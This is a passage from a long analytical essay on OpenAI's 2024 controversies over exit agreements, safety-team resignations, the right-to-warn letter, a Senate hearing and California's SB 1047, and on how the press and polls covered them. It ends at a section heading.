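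Kwon has a weaker claim to ignorance, because the letter he signed contained the demand in plain language. When Vox asked how the clauses got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI gave no direct answer. Kwon said the company was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem.

None of the leaked documents contradicts Altman's claim that OpenAI never took back vested equity. But the claim doesn't answer the complaint, because a threat to take back equity can work without being carried out. The claim would also have remained literally true if OpenAI had excluded someone from a tender offer, since that person would still own the units but have no way to sell them.

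### From the voice dispute to the new committee

Johansson's dispute with OpenAI became public between Piper's two reports. On 20 May OpenAI withdrew "Sky", the GPT-4o voice that listeners had compared to hers. She said Altman had asked her in September 2023 to lend the company her voice, that she had refused, and that he had asked again just before GPT-4o's launch. OpenAI denied imitating her and said it had hired another actress before Altman approached her.

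On Thursday 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and released former staff from it, unless the company had promised not to criticise them in return. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as the release of "a majority" of past employees. Piper called it a huge step beyond the first apology, but noted that OpenAI had still not promised to let everyone sell in future tender offers. A spokesperson had told her only that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they went to work, and that the company didn't expect this to change.

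On 28 May, OpenAI announced a safety and security committee, with Altman as a member, to advise on critical decisions across its projects. The same day, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic, a rival, to continue the same research. Sutskever later started his own AI company, Safe Superintelligence. Hinton had begun warning about AI full-time after he left Google in 2023, but the two leaders of Superalignment went back to building AI, and less famous people took over the public criticism of OpenAI.

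### Danger from AI or trouble at OpenAI

One explanation for why these events did not revive fear of AI is that coverage shifted from the danger of the technology to the conduct of one company and its chief executive. How a story is framed affects what readers see as the solution. If the problem is that nobody knows how to control advanced AI, the solution is more research or a law, but if the problem is that Altman can't be trusted, OpenAI can solve it with better contracts or a different chief executive.

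Several reports from those two weeks fit this explanation. Goldman and Kahn followed Leike's reasons with a reminder of the board crisis. Stephanie Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, in The Information, introduced Leike's thread as "big drama" in "classic OpenAI fashion". Sigal Samuel of Vox cited sources who blamed the resignations on a gradual loss of trust in Altman. Kahn's story about computing power included the Johansson dispute as another reason to doubt OpenAI's word. A CNBC report, republished by NBC Bay Area as *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*, treated the contracts, the Johansson dispute and the end of Superalignment as parts of a "mounting controversy" for OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* mentioned extinction only in a clause about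 the Superalignment team's purpose.

These are only a few articles, and nobody seems to have classified a full sample. One exception was Salib, who argued in Lawfare that the resignations made the corporate-politics reading of the board crisis harder to believe. He reasoned that people who thought AI was deadly serious would leave the best place in the world to work on the problem only if the company had abandoned it. The argument is good, but it became weaker six days later, when Leike found somewhere else to do the same work.

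The resignations were a story about a company from the first day, so it is also not quite right to say that the coverage changed its subject. Leike complained about priorities and resources, and Kokotajlo said that he had lost trust in the leadership. Both believed that the technology was dangerous, but the inside knowledge they were willing to share was about their employer. Readers learned a lot about OpenAI but almost nothing new about what its models could do, so a reporter who wanted to write about extinction that week would have had to repeat the arguments of 2023.

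A story about Altman's character can also last a long time. In April 2026, Mother Jones (2026) was still writing about whether he should be in charge of such powerful technology, after Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the *New Yorker* had interviewed more than 100 people about him. The board-crisis frame therefore helps explain why people who followed the news about OpenAI did not become more afraid of AI, but it does much less to explain why the coverage was short.

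### Whether the correction closed the story

Another possible explanation is that the exit terms, unlike the risk of extinction, were a problem OpenAI could fix. Within six days of Piper's first report, the company had apologised, rewritten its paperwork and released most of the people it had silenced. After that, it could tell any reporter who asked about the contracts that it had already fixed them.

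The dates partly support this. Altman's apology on 18 May did not end the story. He offered to help former employees only if they contacted him, and Piper soon had documents that were hard to reconcile with his apology. The release on 23 May was much more complete and left mainly technical questions, such as who could sell in a tender offer and how many people had mutual clauses. So the correction probably shortened the coverage of the contracts.

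But a fix can't explain why the story about Leike's complaint faded at about the same time as the one about the contracts, because OpenAI did not fix what he complained about. The company did not restore the team or announce that it had found the missing computing power. Its new committee, which was meant to reassure people, was a response of sorts, but it included the chief executive, whom Leike had implicitly criticised.

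The correction also made later criticism easier. Twelve days after the release, former OpenAI employees were among those who signed the right-to-warn letter. But the correction did not remove every reason to keep quiet. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three researchers OpenAI had fired warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, while the company said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

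### Regulators and senators

The strongest evidence that the correction did not end the dispute came on 13 July, when the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had made staff waive their right to federal whistleblower rewards and required them to get its consent before giving information to the authorities. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report possible violations to the agency. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

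This was a new and unproven accusation, although it grew out of the same kind of paperwork. The public had learned in May that former employees could not criticise OpenAI in a newspaper. In their complaint to a regulator, the whistleblowers alleged that they could not speak freely to the government either, and the May release had not clearly settled whether they could.

On 22 July five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman. They asked whether OpenAI would honour its 20% pledge, whether it would enforce its remaining non-disparagement agreements, and whether it would let government agencies test its next major model before release. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote separately about the agreements at the start of August, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent their own questions a week later.

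Altman responded publicly around the start of August, saying that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work "across the entire company". This differed from the 2023 promise. OpenAI had then described Superalignment as an addition to its existing work on making products such as ChatGPT safe. The new wording could cover that existing work, so the company could meet the target without doing more research on controlling superintelligence.

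The letters and the complaint revived the story among officials two months after the first reports. This timing roughly fits Peters and Hogwood's study, in which institutions were most active at the height of public concern or just after it. As in the press coverage in May, most of the questions were about how OpenAI treated its employees and whether it kept its promises, and the company could answer each of them in writing. There was no vote or deadline for a public decision, as there would soon be in California with SB 1047.

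### The departures after May

Safety researchers continued to leave through the summer. In August John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over responsibility for alignment research, also went to Anthropic. Brockman began a sabbatical around the same time. Fortune (2024) noted that their departures drew attention to Altman again, and that some people on social media speculated that he was the reason staff were leaving.

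Goldman (2024) published the only overall count in *Exodus at OpenAI* on 26 August. Kokotajlo told her that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the long-term safety of AGI, and that about 16 were left. Goldman named eight researchers who had left since around May, in addition to Sutskever and Leike. The names make a large loss credible, but the totals are Kokotajlo's estimate, and he had left the company four months earlier. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record but gave no figures.

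The count is also little help in explaining why people left. Kokotajlo could not speak for all of them, though he suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it. He acknowledged that some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Goldman's story about the safety staff also included the argument that their work was unnecessary, because well-known AI researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the whole concern was overblown.

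In late September Fortune (2024) reported that Murati was leaving on the same day as McGrew, by then chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research. Their departures were much bigger business news than the August count, but they make it harder to treat every exit as a protest about safety, because Kahn's sources had named Murati and McGrew among those who refused Superalignment its computing power. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October, and OpenAI broke up his team as well.

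By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI had lost almost half of its long-term safety staff, a larger loss than the one in May. He described it as "people sort of individually giving up". Reporters had covered the two May resignations intensively, when both came on the same day and one of the two men explained why he left. The later departures were spread over several months, so reporters had no comparable day to cover, and most of the people who left made no public statement.

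## The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They named human extinction as one of the risks of AI, but their requests were about who should be free to talk about such risks, and to whom.

### What the signatories claimed and asked for

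The signatories' main claim was that AI companies know much that outsiders don't about what their systems can and cannot do, how well the protective measures work, and how high the risk is for different kinds of harm. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Until governments supervised the companies effectively, the signatories argued, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements allowed these employees to raise their concerns only with the company itself.

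They asked the companies for four commitments:

1. not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, and not to punish critics through their vested equity;
2. to create a way for current and former staff to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
3. to let staff raise such concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
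4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories' fourth principle was that employees should be free to go to the public until their company had an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns. Once it did, employees should try that process first.

| Employer | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
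| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

No current OpenAI employee signed by name. The only current employee who did was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic. He wrote that he had nothing to warn about at either company and particularly wanted to show that the letter was not just about OpenAI. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

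Jacob Hilton, one of the former OpenAI employees, explained the letter's reasoning in posts that Mowshowitz collected in *OpenAI #8*. He said that AI companies mostly reassured the public through voluntary promises, and that outsiders had no good way to check whether the companies kept them. He gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for testing models for dangerous abilities. He thought it was a good document, but if OpenAI gave the testers too little time, the testers could complain only to OpenAI.

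### What Kokotajlo and Saunders told the press

The letter contained no incidents or test results, so reporters relied on what its organisers told them. Kevin Roose broke the story in the *New York Times*. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, told Roose that he had once expected AGI in 2050 but now saw a 50% chance of it by 2027, and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He said he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but not much changed.

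William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI in February, complained of an attitude of releasing things first and fixing them afterwards. Kokotajlo wrote on X that nobody knew whether AI systems would still serve human interests as they became smarter, and that the companies building them were largely governing themselves.

Only one of their claims was about a particular event. In 2022, Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. The two companies' joint deployment safety board was supposed to review major models before release. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft went ahead without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told Roose that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI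 model. Readers therefore had a second-hand, disputed account of a test about two years old, with no identified victim.

### The gap in whistleblower law

US whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. In 2024, a company that released a powerful model after hurried testing was not necessarily breaking any law, so an employee who reported it might have no protection. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, told Roose that employees were "an important line of safety defence", which would disappear if they couldn't speak without retribution.

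An employee with a concern also had to guess which rules applied. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until the crisis of November 2023, told a Senate hearing in September that someone inside a company might have to judge whether a worry about AI was enough of a financial issue for the Securities and Exchange Commission to protect them. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, said at the same hearing that she had to work out for herself when reporting a problem would breach her confidentiality agreement. Saunders said that employees didn't know which part of the government would understand a technical concern.

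Whistleblower attorney Stephen Kohn thought the gap was narrower. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) cites his point that about 45 states, including California, have public policy exceptions. He thought these should cover an AI developer with a valid concern about a catastrophe, even if nobody had broken a law.

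If Kohn is right, the signatories overstated the problem, though probably not by much. He was referring to concerns raised with the authorities, while the signatories also wanted to be able to warn the public. Employees also generally use these state exceptions by suing after they have lost their jobs, so they would have had to risk dismissal to find out whether a court thought the exception covered AI.

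Mowshowitz noted that even a safety law that officials found hard to enforce would have narrowed the gap, because employees could have reported violations of it. Toner similarly told the senators that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules".

### How the press and the companies responded

Extinction featured prominently in the early coverage. The New York Post (2024) wrote of a threat to humanity and quoted the letter's line on extinction, as did VentureBeat. But VentureBeat also put the letter at the end of a long list of OpenAI's troubles, including the board crisis, the May resignations and the dispute over Scarlett Johansson's voice. Roose gave a similar list.

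On 5 June, Geoff Bennett of PBS NewsHour read out the letter's phrase about human extinction and asked, to laughter, "What do these folks know that we don't?" (transcript by Bennett and Hudgins). Bobby Allyn, an NPR reporter, called the danger "kind of a theoretical academic exercise" and quickly moved on to deepfakes and misinformation, which he described as real risks. They spent the rest of the segment on whether publishers should sell their articles to OpenAI. Allyn could not have answered Bennett's question from the letter, because the signatories had not disclosed what they knew.

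Fast Company's *OpenAI insiders’ latest open letter is a warning against AI* asked whether each new open letter about AI was having less effect, since there had already been scores of them. Mitchell told the magazine that she had declined to sign several letters she agreed with, partly out of fatigue. She thought the right-to-warn letter was better than most because its demands were less vague.

Fast Company also cited an open letter that had worked, which hundreds of OpenAI employees sent to the board in November 2023, after which Altman got his job back. But those employees had threatened to resign, and the company could not have run without them. The thirteen people who signed the June 2024 letter had much less leverage, since eight had already left the companies they were warning about and four of the others signed anonymously.

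Newton wrote *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* for his newsletter Platformer, and Sherwood News republished it. He said he had seen the same sequence at several technology companies. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, then executives lose interest and funding runs out. Some staff speak out, and the company dissolves the team and announces that safety is now everybody's job. Newton sympathised with people who warn about problems before they happen, but he found the allegations thin and admitted that the argument over AI safety had begun to feel "a bit tedious".

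OpenAI's response gave reporters little to pursue. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She added that employees could already use an anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment.

The liveliest dispute was over the fourth commitment. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protections in principle but thought that the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential information on their own judgement. He argued that this could be dangerous in itself and that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had asked for her views on product launches even though they knew she might object. Mowshowitz supported the first three commitments but thought that the fourth went too far. The signatories' reply,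 that a company could largely avoid such disclosures by setting up an internal process that worked, was fair. Still, people who already worried about AI were debating the rules for disclosure instead of the information that staff might reveal.

### Whether a request about procedure could hold attention

The letter may have failed to hold public attention partly because of its subject. Hotlines and confidentiality clauses are dull, and a company can agree with the principle without conceding that its products are dangerous. OpenAI had already granted part of the first request in May, when it dropped its ban on criticism. The signatories also set no deadline for the companies to reply, so reporters had no set date to return to the story.

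But the exit agreements were also about contract terms, and Kelsey Piper's reports on them kept making news for almost a week. She had obtained leaked documents signed by executives, and the former employees she wrote about could lose a fortune. The letter had nothing comparable, so its lack of evidence probably mattered more than its subject.

Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook in 2021 are a useful comparison, partly because Lessig advised her as well. Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents, and in September the *Wall Street Journal* published a series of articles based on them. Some of the documents described Facebook's own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls, so parents could see who might be getting hurt. Haugen revealed her identity on television on 3 October and testified before a Senate subcommittee two days later. Other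 news organisations then got the documents and published more stories that month.

The newspapers had documents, so they could keep publishing after the first story, and the senators could question Haugen while the public was still paying attention. The 2024 signatories published everything on a single day, and Saunders did not testify until 17 September, fifteen weeks after the letter.

Haugen also had a better legal route. She complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that Facebook had misled its investors. Misleading investors is illegal, so existing whistleblower law could cover her complaint. That route would have been harder to use for a warning that a private company might one day build something uncontrollable.

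The signatories' answer to the complaint that they gave too few details was that their confidentiality agreements forbade them to give any, which was why they had written the letter. Newton accepted this as a possible explanation. After OpenAI's concessions in May, former employees could criticise the company but still had to keep its secrets. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the testing organisation METR, thought confidentiality was the bigger restriction, because it would rule out any criticism based on what someone had seen inside the company.

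The answer is reasonable, but nobody outside the companies could tell how much the signatories were holding back. Nanda said he had nothing to report. The others may have known of serious dangers, or they may mostly have had general worries they were already free to express. Haugen had taken documents without waiting for permission, while the signatories asked the companies to change the rules first. Asking first was more responsible if the information could have helped someone steal or misuse a model, but it gave newspapers nothing new to report in the second week.

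Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had not signed the letter, made a more specific accusation. He had worked on the Superalignment team until OpenAI fired him in April, reportedly for leaking. By his own account, which Mowshowitz summarised, he had written a memo about the company's poor security and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. He said OpenAI told him that the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned. If this is accurate, OpenAI punished him for using the kind of internal channel that the signatories wanted to protect. But readers had only his side, and on the day the letter came out he published a 165-page paper about superintelligence, which Newton preferred to the letter.

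The letter's influence on officials lasted longer than the news coverage. When Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman in August, they cited Roose's report. That month, Fortune reported that Kokotajlo and Saunders had also written to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, saying that OpenAI's objections to his bill "do not seem in good faith". Both men were now arguing for legislation rather than voluntary commitments.

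### The Senate hearing in September

On 17 September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley held a hearing called "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". It was their subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress, according to Blumenthal's office. The witnesses were Toner, Saunders, Mitchell and David Evan Harris, who had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Meta. Kokotajlo did not testify.

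In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) gave the kind of detail the letter lacked. He wrote that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He attached the right-to-warn letter as an appendix. Under questioning, he added that OpenAI often gave customers a release date before deciding how much safety work to do.

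Saunders's claim about security was specific, and he made it under oath. It was consistent with Aschenbrenner's complaint, although the two had worked in the same part of the company and were not fully independent witnesses. But Saunders was describing a weakness, not a theft, and he had left OpenAI seven months earlier.

He also said that o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days before the hearing, was the first model to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He thought AGI was plausible within three years and put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" in about that time at 10% or more.

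Toner concentrated on how differently people inside and outside the companies thought about AGI. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) wrote that policymakers often treated it as science fiction or marketing, while many of the engineers building it took it entirely seriously and feared they would be unable to control it. She also told the senators that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, but she was citing public reports, and Roose had already covered the claim in June.

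*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records how carefully Toner answered questions. Hawley read out Altman's 2023 assurance to the Senate that OpenAI tested every new system extensively before release, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said that one could describe the company's work that way, and that the question was how much testing was enough and who decided. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended on how fast the company's research progressed. These were honest answers to difficult questions, but they gave reporters no clear accusation.

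The senators spent much of the hearing on other subjects, including election deepfakes, sexual images of children, journalists' pay and online privacy. Several already had bills on these problems, which had identifiable victims. Blumenthal and Hawley had published principles for licensing AI developers but had no finished bill to vote on.

Specialist publications seem to have provided most of the coverage, though large newspapers may have carried stories too. TechTarget and The Decoder both reported Saunders's claim that employees could have stolen GPT-4. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) gave a short account the same day, and a whistleblower news site followed a week later. A TIME opinion piece that autumn used the hearing to urge policymakers to take AGI seriously.

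At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders gave his three-year estimate, but Mitchell said she didn't know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system. Harris said the senators might not need an answer. He had been to conferences with researchers who feared extinction, and had found that the laws they wanted were almost the same as the ones he wanted for dealing with deepfakes and discrimination.

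## The fight over SB 1047 and its veto

State senator Scott Wiener released an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, three months before the Superalignment leaders resigned. The bill grew out of the alarm about AI in 2023, but former OpenAI employees soon joined the campaign for it. Unlike their own letter, the bill required a yes-or-no decision from an official, the governor, by 30 September.

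### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further to adapt it, took on the same duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, an open letter to the two investment firms, that no publicly released model had yet reached 10²⁶ operations, so Californians were debating rules for systems they had not used.

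Developers had to guard against four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same would be committing a crime such as one requiring intent or gross negligence;
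- other harms of comparable severity.

Extinction is not on the list, though the third item could cover some cases of lost control.

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft, make sure they could shut it down, and publish a safety protocol with trade secrets removed. Before release, the bill required them to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. It prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also gave them 72 hours to report a safety incident to California's Attorney General and required an outside auditor to check their compliance every year from 2026.

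Only the Attorney General could sue a developer over these duties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A court could also award damages or order the developer to stop the violation.

The bill's whistleblower section addressed the legal gap that the right-to-warn signatories had complained about. It would have forbidden companies to stop employees from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. It would also have required companies to run an anonymous internal process for complaints. But the section protected only disclosures to officials, so it did not meet the signatories' request to speak openly to the public.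 Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about this part of the bill in their long letters to lawmakers (The Markup, 2024).

### How the bill changed

Wiener narrowed the bill several times. In June he added the $100 million test and removed a clause that would have covered cheaper models if they performed as well as the largest ones. The biggest changes came on 15 August. Calvin listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

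| Subject | Before 15 August | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with a nine-member board to approve its rules |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases |
| Compliance report | Certified under penalty of perjury | A signed statement with no perjury clause |
| Fines | Possible without any harm | Only for actual harm or an imminent threat |

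These concessions plainly followed the industry's objections rather than public opinion. In a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) on 4 and 5 August, 56% of California voters wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 16% wanted to drop it, though AIPI's polls need some caution because it campaigns for measures against catastrophic AI risk. Anthropic, which had asked for amendments, concluded after the changes that the bill would probably do more good than harm, but OpenAI still opposed it.

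### The case for the bill

Supporters argued that the bill mostly made companies do what they had already promised. OpenAI and its competitors had made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models, but nobody could penalise them for breaking those commitments. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it required no licence or government permission. A company that already tested its models honestly would have had to do some extra paperwork and hire an auditor.

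In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) drew on their experience at OpenAI to argue against relying on a company's word. They cited OpenAI's exit agreements, the disputed release of GPT-4 in India, and the company's security problems. They conceded that none of this had caused a catastrophe, but they believed this was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. To people who preferred a federal law, they replied that Congress could override California's whenever it passed one.

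On 9 September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, a larger group joined them. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a statement supporting the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Jan Leike and Hinton signed. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*, which counted 113 names, cited a *San Francisco Standard* tally of 37 signatories who worked at companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

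Far more current employees signed the September statement than the right-to-warn letter, so the statement is much better evidence that worry about AI extended beyond a few people who had fallen out with OpenAI. It still contained no new facts about any model.

### The case against it

SB 1047 gave developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, good reason to worry. It required them to plan for what others might do with modified copies, even though anyone can copy and alter published weights and the developer can't take them back. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* called the requirements technically infeasible and warned that they would reduce access to the most advanced models. Wiener replied that the shutdown rule applied only to copies under the developer's control. His reply did not address the duty of care,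 which might still have led a cautious legal department to advise against publishing.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the bill would hinder investment, weaken America's lead and create arbitrary obstacles. Investors had a point about the bill's thresholds, because the cost of training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Their claim that companies would leave California was weaker. Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, said that companies outside the state would be free of the burden. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. Its definition of a developer did not depend on where the company was based.

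Other opponents thought California was the wrong government to act. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the business lobby called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Three California Democrats in Congress, Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, urged a veto, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the congressional opponents cited work on AI already under way in Washington. The objection had some force because biological weapons and attacks on power grids are national problems, but it depended on Congress passing legislation.

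Pelosi's opposition also gave other opponents something to cite. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, which is hostile to the campaign against the bill, Pelosi relied partly on criticism from the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi.

### Whether founders could go to jail

In a June letter organised by Y Combinator, startup founders claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was false, although the bill did contain a perjury clause at the time.

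The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) let a developer claim an exemption before training a model by certifying, under penalty of perjury, why the model would not have a hazardous capability. Developers without an exemption had to certify each year that they were complying. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. Under the June version, a developer who claimed the exemption in good-faith error still counted as having complied if it reported the error in time and stopped operating the model. The bill also didn't apply to developers whose models cost less than $100 million to train, a group that included nearly all the founders who were being warned about it.

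A critic named Lengerich made the better argument in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, saying that perjury made sense for statements about the past, but that nobody could be sure how others would later judge a forecast of a general-purpose technology's risks. An honest developer would probably have won in court but might still have dreaded the case. Andreessen Horowitz's warning of jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities was closer to the bill's text than the founders' letter was.

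Wiener overstated his case too. He told Politico's California newsletter, in *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), that the bill would not send anyone to prison. As he acknowledged in his letter ten days later, the bill at that time could have sent an executive to prison for deliberately lying to the state. He also wrote in the letter that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe, but the August amendments would have been unnecessary if the bill had already ruled out earlier penalties.

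After 15 August the bill no longer contained the perjury clause, and the final version created no new crime. Existing law on false documents still applied, as it does to other papers companies file with the state.

### How polls on the bill got different answers

Both sides claimed public support. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), published in July, found support for the bill among Californians who had read arguments for and against it. In August, a poll by the firm Bold Decision found opposition. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), which presented that poll, named no client, but *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (Lovely, 2024) reported that the California Chamber of Commerce was promoting the result just before the final votes.

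In September, Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, paid for YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a national poll. The same week, AIPI wrote a questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the results.

| Poll | Respondents | What they read first | Support | Oppose |
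|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Californians | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | Fines on small startups, "state bureaucrats" and lost jobs | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov, 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationally | Safety tests to prevent catastrophic harm | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

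Bold Decision told respondents nothing about weapons or cyberattacks, and YouGov told them nothing about costs. The claim about small startups was also misleading, since the bill's duties applied only to developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. Among likely California voters, support was 34 points higher in the poll with balanced wording than in Bold Decision's a month earlier. Wiener had amended the bill between the two polls, but few respondents can have followed the amendments closely enough for that to explain the gap.

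In YouGov's second question, 80% favoured Newsom signing the bill, and the sponsors publicised that figure. Respondents could choose only between signing and rejecting it, although 10% had just said they weren't sure whether they supported it. Fortune (2024) repeated the nearly 80% figure when it reported the veto.

AIPI and Ball's poll is the most trustworthy because people on opposite sides agreed on the questions. Even so, the supporters' lead depended on what respondents had just read. Supporters led by 37 points on the first question, by 26 when respondents weighed longer arguments, and by 15 when they saw lists of the politicians, companies and experts on each side. Most Californians probably liked the bill when someone described it fairly, but few seem to have held a firm view. Neither YouGov nor Rosenblatt reported how many people had heard of SB 1047 before being surveyed. A governor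 takes little risk by vetoing a bill with broad but weak support, especially if people don't base their votes on AI.

### What Newsom objected to

Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday 29 September, a day before his deadline. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI. But he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He wrote that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

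The bill's text partly supports Newsom. The state agency could have changed the limit on computing power from 2027, but the $100 million cost minimum could change only with inflation. The agency therefore could not have brought a cheaper model under the law, however dangerous it was. Newsom was less fair when he wrote that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters, and a harmless use would have needed little beyond the paperwork for the whole model. Newsom criticised the bill for not going far enough as well as for going too far, as Wiener complained in a statement that TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quoted, but the veto left both small and large models unregulated.

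Newsom noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous month. Fortune counted 17 AI bills, including measures on election deepfakes and watermarks for AI-generated material. The problems these bills addressed already had victims or examples that a legislator could show voters. The harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent had not happened, and Newsom wanted evidence about where AI was heading before regulating them.

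### How a decision kept the story going

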